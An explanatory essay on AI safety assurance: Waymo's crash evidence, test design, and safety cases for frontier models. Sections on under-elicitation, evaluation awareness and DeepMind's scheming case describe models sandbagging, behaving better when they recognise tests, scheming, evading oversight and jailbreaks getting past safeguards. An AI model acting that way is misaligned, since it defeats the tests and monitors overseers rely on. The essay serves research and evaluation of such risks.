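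Independent researchers have found a smaller but still substantial advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The results varied widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. The study ended in 2024 and counted police-reportable crashes, including ones without injuries, so its figures are not directly comparable with Waymo's.

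Together this is strong evidence that, on the city streets where it operates, Waymo's fleet has been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. It does not show the same for deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The total of 271 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes a single unchanging system and no deaths, and it uses a national death rate that includes motorcycles and lorries on every kind of road.

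Waymo claims that each version is "safe enough" before releasing it, in a safety case whose main goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Staff divide up the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria and test every candidate version against them, looking at the vehicle, its driving and how the company runs the service. Waymo then uses the crash record to check whether this process worked, not as the safety case itself. It has published the approach, but its public summary does not include the complete argument and evidence for a particular release, so outsiders can examine the crash counts much more closely than the reasoning behind the release.

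### What happens after a software update

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is an average over many versions of the software, and it can barely change when one version is bad. Suppose the newest version had driven 5 million of the 271 million miles and crashed as often as people do. It would have been in about 19 injury crashes instead of the expected 3 or so, but the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

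A new version can build up its own record, but how quickly depends on the type of harm. The table applies the 3/n rule to the human rates that Waymo uses and to the national death rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one that a new version needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
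| Death | 0.011 | 275 million |

Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so the company could find out fairly quickly whether a new version of its software injures people more often than human drivers do. Finding out the same about deaths would take much longer, and by then the company would probably have replaced the software several times.

Whether miles driven by the old version count as evidence for the new one depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate this for a version that had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence given the strong starting evidence described above. If the assessor is certain that its successor is at least as safe, the successor needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is more than the first version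 needed, because the assessor started with a 90% belief that the first version met a very demanding goal but has only an 80% belief that the successor is no worse than the first.

A gradual release limits the harm if the assessor is wrong. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which a small fleet first shows that it can operate safely for a short period. Each safe period supports a prediction about the next, and the company expands the fleet only as far as that prediction justifies. The method exposes fewer people to rare failures early on, but it does not make those failures easier to detect.

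### The freeway pause of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on 11 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city that had them.

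None of this contradicts the 82%. The human figures in that comparison exclude freeways, where Waymo says it has driven only limited miles. Waymo also says the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury, so it would not have counted as an injury crash anyway. A car can have an excellent crash record and still behave alarmingly in situations that are rare or have so far ended harmlessly. Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that such risk hot spots, including negligent driving and shifting risk from one group to another, matter to public acceptance alongside the net failure rate.

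More worryingly, Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May, filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones, and resumed the service later in the year. On 19 November it filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still developing the remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet.

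Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025, after its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their warning lights flashing. Most of the reported incidents came after that date, so NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had worked, as The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* explains. A larger fleet or closer attention could explain part of the increase, but the fix did not end the problem.

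To support a claim about one hazard, the team needs to count encounters with that hazard rather than miles. If Waymo wanted to show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 separate encounters without a failure. It could stage many of these on a track or in simulation, if the cones, signs and police cars vary as much as real ones do. California has asked for proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and total mileage cannot provide it.

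### When the use is not known in advance

Waymo can at least say what its product is for and count how many miles it has driven. People use a general-purpose model to write code, discuss an illness or plan a holiday, and there is no obvious unit, like a mile, for measuring all that use. A developer can count conversations, but a million requests for recipes would be very weak evidence about the model's medical advice.

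Distribution shift means that the inputs in real use differ from those in the tests. Sometimes the kinds of input stay the same and only their proportions change. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 0.1% of short conversations and 3% of long ones. On a test set in which 98% of conversations are short, its failure rate is about 0.16%. If a clinic then uses the same model for patients with chronic illnesses, and 60% of their conversations are long, the rate rises to about 1.8%, more than eleven times as high.

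A developer who has separate test results for short and long conversations can reweight them to predict the overall result for a different mix of the two. Reweighting can't account for kinds of use that the tests left out, such as a customer connecting the model to a hospital's prescribing system. Users also change their behaviour as they come to trust a model, and may stop checking its answers or give it harder tasks. The developer of a narrow product can restrict use to what the tests covered, but the developer of a general one has to sample real conversations, with care for privacy, and turn what it finds into new tests. Releasing the model to a small group first provides some of this information while exposing fewer people to any failures.

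### Tests that miss what a model can do

A safety argument often depends on showing that a model cannot do something dangerous, and a weak test can make this look true when it isn't. This problem is called under-elicitation, and it occurs when testers fail to draw out an ability the model has. They may write poor prompts, withhold tools, allow too little time, or count refusals as inability.

Repeated attempts alone can make an attacker much more likely to succeed. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 3% of attempts, a tester who tries once will most likely record a failure. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success has a 95% chance of getting one. The test has to account for how many attempts a real attacker could make, as well as their tools and patience.

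Researchers can measure how well elicitation works by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. A little further training on a few good examples often recovered the full ability without the password. The researchers warn that this method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, for instance if the model is better at the task than any available person.

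*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial test. One team trained some models to underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging, and a second team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Further training recovered the hidden performance, even with a single correct example, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging.

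The second finding matters less for a safety case than it might seem, because the developer mainly needs to know how capable the model can become, whatever the reason for its earlier score. The developer should train the model on the task before concluding that the model can't do it, and report how much effort the testers made. It should also leave a margin between the testers' best score and the level that would be dangerous, because better prompts and tools may appear after release.

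### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that a request is artificial and behave differently as a result, whereas a stop sign looks the same to a self-driving car whether or not an engineer is watching. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this experiment, so its figures are an early measurement and may not describe current systems.

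There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports the OpenAI and Apollo Research work in which training sharply reduced scheming. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models misbehaved less when they thought they were in a test than when they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test, and the same training might reduce scheming less in real use.

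A validation report can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves in real use if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of about 1.1%. If a later version recognises 99%, they will measure about 0.15% and may report a sevenfold improvement, even though the model behaves the same in real use. Running more trials would make the measured rate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real one.

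Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, including their untidy files and irrelevant details, but disguising tests gets more difficult as models improve. Developers can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the test results do not apply to real use. If it doesn't, the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

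Developers can also estimate how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested by altering its internal activity. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests after Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test. However, the intervention may damage other abilities or leave some of the awareness intact.

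Data from real use avoids the problem of artificial tests because the model's actions have real consequences, whatever the model believes. The developer can compare how often the model misbehaves in use and in tests, and a large gap would suggest that the tests are misleading. The comparison works only for misbehaviour that the monitors can detect, and it begins only after people have started to rely on the model. It suits frequent, minor failures much better than rare, irreversible ones.

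## How do developers argue that a general-purpose model is safe?

People use frontier models in many ways that developers can't foresee, so developers now argue mainly that a model won't cause a catastrophe whatever people do with it, rather than that it does a particular job safely.

Much of the later work builds on a framework that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. The developer first describes everything it plans to deploy, including other software and the people who review flagged outputs. It lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) leaving the company's servers, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the deployment into small subsystems, such as one AI agent and the classifier that monitors it. The developer argues that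 each subsystem is unlikely to cause any of the listed outcomes on its own, and then that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

The framework gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the whole period of deployment. If the deployment has a million subsystems, each could have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe alone, and that would leave no allowance for harm they cause together. By the 3/n rule, nobody could establish such a rate by testing. The developer therefore needs an argument about the model itself, which covers every copy at once. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four types:

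- Inability: the model could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even with plenty of computing power and nobody watching.
- Control: the model might be able to cause the outcome, but outside measures such as monitoring prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the outcome but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: an AI adviser, at least as credible as human experts, judges the model to be safe.

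*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* predicts that as models become more capable, developers will move from arguing that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe towards arguing that it is trustworthy, and eventually towards deferring to AI advisers that judge it safe. Trustworthiness is much harder to establish than inability, because the developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use, including on rare inputs that the tests missed. One proposal is to argue that the model would cause a catastrophe only if it were faking good behaviour while waiting for an opportunity, and then to show that it isn't faking. Another is to read from the model's internal activity whether it believes its actions are harmless. Both probably need fundamental research. Deference raises the same difficulty, since the developer must first show that the adviser is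 trustworthy. The paper rates sixteen specific arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work on very powerful systems, and none gets full marks on all three.

Two related proposals focus more on process and open problems than on the types of argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) urges companies to develop processes for writing and reviewing safety cases and to share what they learn. *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) lists open problems, including what the main claim should be and how far current training rewards models for deception. A trustworthiness argument has to answer the question about deception, whereas an inability argument can mostly leave it open as long as the tests show what the model can do.

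### An inability argument, step by step

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Their template starts with ways in which the model might contribute to a cyberattack, derives test tasks from them, specifies the conditions of the tests and connects the results to the main claim. An example might look like this:

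1. Claim: the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk in its planned deployment.
2. Risk model: someone with little training uses the model to break into a company's network and shut it down.
3. Proxy task: the model must break into a small simulated network with realistic weaknesses.
4. Elicitation: testers give the model hacking tools, plenty of time and extra training on similar tasks.
5. Result: the model fails all 50 attempts.
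6. Smaller claim: the model cannot carry out the attack in the risk model.

Step 6 follows from step 5 only on the unstated premise that a model capable of the real attack would also succeed at the proxy task. This premise holds only if the task is no harder than the attack. Suppose the attacker needs to find just one badly configured server, but the testers ask the model to take over a well-defended network. The model could fail the test and still be capable of the attack. The harder the task, the weaker the evidence that a model that fails it is incapable of the attack.

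The proxy task also leaves out the human attacker. Even a beginner might notice that the model is stuck, restart it or look something up, and so may succeed with a model that fails alone. The developer could run trials with human beginners, or choose a proxy task so easy that a model that fails it would probably fail at the real attack even with a beginner's help.

The extra training in step 4 doesn't show how much attackers could gain by connecting the model to better software. Testers are unlikely to find the best possible software, so Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expect them to argue either that their software is about as good as an attacker's, or that the developer will notice improvements in time and repeat the tests.

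If 50 attempted attacks all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 6% by the 3/n rule, so the developer would need more runs or a reason why attackers could not keep trying.

Even a sound argument from step 2 to step 6 covers only one risk model. To support the main claim, the developer has to repeat the process for expert attackers, agents acting alone and any other serious possibility, then argue that the list of risk models is complete enough.

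### When the model passes the test

An inability argument needs a task that the model fails, and such tasks are becoming scarce in cybersecurity. In April 2026, a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

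The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that either model could defeat an alert security team. But a developer who wanted to claim that the models can't carry out a real attack would have to find a task that is no harder than one and that the models still fail. Finding such a task looks hopeless, because many real networks are easier to break into than the one the models took over. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for cyber abilities in the company's safety policy.

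GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have given only weak support to an inability argument, because they showed only that it could not take over a hardened network under the conditions tested. Most attackers would choose a less well-defended one.

A safety argument can also expire without a new model, because attackers may find better prompts or tools for the old one. Suppose a model can handle tasks of up to two hours, a dangerous attack takes eight, and better tools double the model's limit every four months. The model would be able to handle the attack after eight months. A safety case should state when its argument expires and which test results would invalidate it sooner.

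*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail for any sufficiently advanced system. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer needs explicit measures to stop people from misusing it. A case for releasing the Astra models has to rely on those safeguards.

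### Arguing that safeguards are enough

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who must spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

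The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and uses classifiers to check every request and answer. It bans suspicious users and checks identities to make it harder for them to return. It also pays people to report jailbreaks (tricks for getting past the safeguards) and updates its models every 24 hours to counter new jailbreaks.

The main claim is that the assistant does not add more than a chosen amount, T, to the harm expected each year. Five claims support it:

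- The assistant could exceed T only by helping novices along one known route to harm.
- The tests of the safeguards give a cautious estimate of the risk a month ahead.
- That estimate is below T.
- If the risk starts to rise towards T, the developer will correct the problem within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A red team, paid to bypass the safeguards, tries to get useful answers to these requests, and the developer records how long each member takes. Instead of banning accounts, which would waste the testers' time, the developer adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received, based on how long a separate team needs to get a new account.

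The developer then converts these times into an estimate of harm. In a simplified form, the calculation is:

expected harm per year = a × D × Σ f(t)p(t)

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from a successful one, f(t) is the share of attackers who give up after time t, and p(t) is the chance that they succeed before then. The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for a world with it. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

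The model treats safeguards purely as a delay. If an attacker makes Q requests a day to an unguarded assistant, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same requests take an extra E(r) days and bring the attacker no closer to success:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

If each productive day requires an attacker to spend two more days searching for jailbreaks, 90 days of work will get them only as far as 30 days would with an unguarded assistant. The table gives invented figures for three groups of attackers.

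| Gives up after | Share of attackers | Success without the assistant | Success with it, unguarded | Success with it, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 90 days | 40% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 180 days | 10% | 1% | 8% | 1.5% |
| All attackers | 100% | 0.14% | 2.25% | 0.35% |

If there are ten attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 14 a year without the assistant, 225 with an unguarded assistant and 35 with a guarded one. The unguarded assistant adds 211 deaths a year and the guarded one adds 21, so the safeguards remove 90% of the added harm. Whether 21 is acceptable depends on T, which can't be derived from this calculation.

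The result is sensitive to the red team's skill. If real attackers need only one day of searching for each productive day, the three success rates with safeguards might be 0.1%, 1% and 3%, and added deaths would rise from 21 to 61. The calculation also assumes the number of attempts stays the same. If an easier attack tempted twice as many people to try, there would be 56 added deaths with the original safeguards.

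The safeguards could also fail suddenly if someone published a universal jailbreak, which works on every request. Clymer and colleagues simulate this with illustrative settings and find that the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still need time to carry out their plans. A developer who responds within a month, by restricting access if necessary, would therefore act in time. Both figures are placeholders, but a developer can use this kind of comparison to set a deadline for responding.

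The example doesn't transfer easily to hacking, because a one-month response would be far too slow if a jailbroken model could help someone take over a network in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem and warn that their argument is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. A safety case for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would need safeguards that work on almost every request from the first day, or evidence that defenders could respond as fast as the attackers.

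Much of the other evidence in the example is expert judgement. Experts decide whether the list of requests is representative, whether the calculation's assumptions are cautious, and what most of its numbers should be. This is probably unavoidable, since nobody has data on hundreds of attempted catastrophes. But the calculation shows which judgements matter, so a reviewer can change one and see the effect.

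### Google DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme

The misuse example assumes that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, partly because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. Google DeepMind tried to establish something similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, argue that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming when the company uses it internally. The argument has two premises:

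1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled person.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Situational awareness is a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, such as how its deployment is set up. Stealth is its ability to recognise and get around oversight. Google DeepMind built eleven tests for situational awareness and five for stealth, and found no concerning level of either in the models it tested.

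The second premise is cautious, because it would be enough for the model to lack one of the two abilities. If an assessor is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness, and the reasons for doubt are unrelated, the assessor can be 99% sure that it lacks at least one. But some reasons for doubt apply to both abilities. For example, if the model hid its abilities throughout testing, all sixteen test results would be misleading.

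*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly at the particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities those tasks tested in real use. The reviewers considered the awareness tests narrow and the stealth tests less independent of one another than their number suggests. They also could not tell whether the "model" in the claim included any tools or long-term memory it might have in use.

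The first premise has less support. Google DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no worked examples or detailed analysis to support this. Their best counterexample is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The error was unintentional and passed through ordinary controls, so a model attempting sabotage might only need to make a similar change look like an honest mistake.

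The reviewers also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 when its faulty software sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes. This example is weaker because the loss is less than half of their $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. They had to choose a threshold because Google DeepMind's case doesn't define one.

The claim also leaves unclear how widely the company would use the model. A few researchers trying it in isolation would create far less opportunity for harm than Google's roughly 185,000 employees using it to work on Search, Android and Chrome. It isn't clear whether anyone relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, so judging the case as research may be fairer.

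This argument will also stop being valid, partly because of developers' own work. It relies on the model not understanding its own situation, but companies have commercial reasons to build that understanding because it makes a model more useful as an agent. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want the safety case to state what behaviour would make it invalid.

### Anthropic's risk reports

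Anthropic has instead combined several types of argument. In its 2025 pilot risk report, it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by deliberately doing poor safety research. The company rated this risk as very low but not completely negligible.

In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman says the team building the case had expected to defend about three large claims but ended up with a few dozen small ones. Some described the team's findings about the model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match those its developers intended. Others described which monitoring should catch a particular kind of misbehaviour. The team then identified nine pathways to harm and wrote a couple of pages on each, explaining why the combined evidence implied a low risk.

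This arrangement lets a developer combine somewhat reassuring alignment tests with somewhat reliable monitoring, rather than rely entirely on either. A reader can also reject the reasoning for one pathway and still accept it for the other eight. However, the reasoning for several pathways may depend on the same evidence. If the model behaved better in the alignment tests because it recognised them, the risk estimates for all of those pathways would be too low.

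Verbal risk ratings such as "very low" are also hard to combine. If each of nine pathways has a 0.1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total could be almost 0.9%. A reader may consider 0.1% "very low" but object to 0.9%. If the company gives only the verbal rating, the reader can't tell which figure is closer to what it means.

Anthropic gave much the same rating in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Later reports have had to account for faster progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in November that the August report had understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. This affects the safety argument as well as forecasts, because faster research leaves less time before the next model makes the old evidence out of date.

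### What safety engineers object to

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued that this whole line of work used the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Supporters recommend safety cases for AI because they have worked in industries such as nuclear power, but that reasoning holds only if AI safety cases keep the features that made the earlier ones work.

One objection is that the link between test results and claims is missing, and critics take their example from the cyber template. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues do supply that link in their outline of an inability argument, so the problem is more in how people write up particular claims than in the general theory.

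Feakins and colleagues also object that most of these cases begin when the model is finished. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They argue that an AI developer should likewise explain how it chose the training data, how it handled dangerous knowledge in the data, and why it adopted one design over another. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues had focused on deployment decisions, including use inside the company, and said only that others could adapt the framework to training decisions.

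Developers can reasonably rely on test results to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model really can't help anyone build a weapon, it doesn't much matter why it can't. An outsider can also repeat a test more easily than reconstruct months of development decisions. Developers have to rely more on testing than aircraft engineers do, because nobody can yet say which training choices make a model honest as confidently as an engineer can say which design choices make a wing stronger.

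The reply gets weaker as models become more capable. An argument that a model is trustworthy depends on how it will behave in untested situations, and the model's training is some of the best evidence about that. If the developer rewarded a model for appearing to finish tasks it hadn't finished, a reviewer should know, even if the model later passes every honesty test.

The remaining objection from Feakins and colleagues is that many published cases start with a single danger that already worries researchers, such as scheming. They want developers to identify hazardous events systematically, record them in a log and link each one to the measures against it. They also say that Hilton and colleagues treat a company's culture as relevant mainly to less capable systems, and they disagree with that view. The critics seem right. Mylius finds in a hazard analysis that staff under pressure to finish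 a project might delay shutting down a dangerous agent, and such a delay would be worse with a more capable agent.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest reviewing each safety case alongside a "risk case", which sets out the argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that reviewing both would be a mistake.

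One example safety case covers two hazardous events: a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the argument is divided into development, deployment and what happens afterwards. In the weapons example, developers can't remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so they train the model to refuse and use a further training method to reduce the remaining harmful answers. Somebody must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. This argument is more complete than a single test score. But its evidence comes from published research on various systems, and it doesn't estimate how much risk is left at any stage, so it shows how to organise a safety case but doesn't show that any model is safe.

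### Safety cases for training

Six months later, OpenAI addressed the gap before deployment. Training had become a more pressing concern over the summer, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence about alignment.

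On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

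According to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the documents should cover three technical areas:

- Alignment training: the developer uses automated and human checks on the training data and adjusts the graders that score the model's work. AI agents look for flawed tasks that a model could exploit to get a high score without doing what the developer wanted. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
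- Containment: several layers of security surround both the sandbox where the model runs and the research systems that host it. Red teams keep looking for weaknesses. The developer stores records of what agents do in training, tests and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: the monitors must catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training run pauses automatically.

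The automatic pause addresses a problem that hazard analysis had identified at frontier companies, which is that a monitor can be right but too slow. It also creates a practical difficulty, because monitors that miss very little usually raise many false alarms. If a run produces a million task attempts each day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, reviewing those 1,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take about 21 people a full working day. If the developer gives only a few alerts high priority, a serious one may end up among the rest. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how well the developer sorts alerts, as well as how many incidents the monitor catches.

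IT Home's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese news report, adds that a developer should be able to trace every use it has made of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models. Without these records, a developer could delete the misaligned model but leave its influence in the next one. A deployment case based only on the next model's test results might never reveal where the problem came from.

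Under the guidelines, researchers should find out how any serious misbehaviour developed. They might remove one part of the training and see whether the behaviour still appears, or generate the model's responses again from an earlier point. The results can directly test a claim in the safety case. For example, if the developer argued that a faulty grader caused the problem, but the behaviour still appears when the model is trained without that grader, the argument is wrong and the fix probably won't work. A new problem that might invalidate the case should also trigger a plan for pausing every affected run.

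By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safeguards for research, internal use and public release, which covers much more of a model's life than the cases that Feakins and colleagues criticised. Their objection about hazards still applies, because a team could describe its alignment training, containment and monitoring in detail without showing which dangers these measures leave uncovered. For instance, a monitor that catches 99% of known misbehaviour may catch none of a kind that nobody has listed.

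## How much confidence does a finished argument deserve?

A safety case usually ends in a flat statement, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The executive or regulator who has to act on it needs to know how far to believe it. The stop-sign detector showed three kinds of doubt that a reviewer might have:

- The evidence may be unsound. The haze result may have come from a different network.
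- The inference may fail. A detector can reach the required average precision and still miss more signs than the safety requirement allows.
- Something may be missing. None of the detector's safety requirements limits how late it may report a sign.

More testing helps only with doubts about the evidence. Fixing a faulty inference takes a better requirement or an extra premise. A gap in the argument is hardest to fix because a reviewer has to notice what is missing.

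Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes defeaters that undermine the evidence, undercut the inference, or rebut the claim itself. If a car with this detector drove through a junction in fog, that would rebut the claim of safety without showing which step of the argument was wrong.

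### How doubt adds up

Imagine an argument that needs ten claims to be true, and a reviewer who is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the doubts are related, the answer changes, but it can't fall below a certain point. The chance that at least one claim is false is never more than the ten doubts added together:

P(all ten true) ≥ 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50

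Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. The reviewer's confidence that all ten are true could be as low as 50% if each claim fails in different circumstances, or as high as 95% if one shared cause would make them all false together. To be 95% sure of all ten without knowing how the doubts are related, the reviewer would need to be 99.5% sure of each.

The 60% and 50% figures are for all ten claims being true, and the probability that the system is safe may be different. The system may be safe even if a claim is false, as when a detector fails its fog requirement but the car only drives in places without fog. It may also be dangerous even if all ten claims are true, because the inference from them to safety fails or the analysts missed a hazard. The probability that the system is safe could therefore be below 50%, even though that is the minimum probability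 that all ten claims are true.

To get from confidence in the argument to risk, the reviewer also has to ask what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the formula:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

The overall risk is P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂, where P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Say the yearly chance of a serious accident is one in 10,000 if the argument is correct and one in 100 if it is wrong. With 60% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is about one in 250, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

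Raising confidence to 95% would lower the chance to about one in 1,700. Leaving confidence at 60% but adding a backup that cuts R₂ to one in 1,000 would lower it to about one in 2,200. A developer with a doubtful argument may therefore do better to spend money on a backup than on more evidence for the same claims.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain facts affect which others. The assessor gives each fact a table of probabilities, and software updates the probability of every fact when evidence arrives. The network's main advantage over multiplying confidences is that it can represent pieces of evidence that share a weakness.

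An assessor believes a model is 80% likely to be safe. The model then passes two tests, both scored by the same automated judge. The assessor is 90% sure that the judge is reliable. A safe model always passes, an unsafe one gets past a reliable judge 10% of the time, and a faulty judge passes everything.

If each test had its own judge, an unsafe model would pass both with probability 0.19² = 0.036, and confidence that the model is safe would rise to 99.1%. With one judge for both tests, the probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109, and confidence rises only to 97.3%. Because the judge may be faulty, confidence can't exceed 97.6% no matter how many more tests it scores, so the assessor would learn more by checking the judge than by adding tests.

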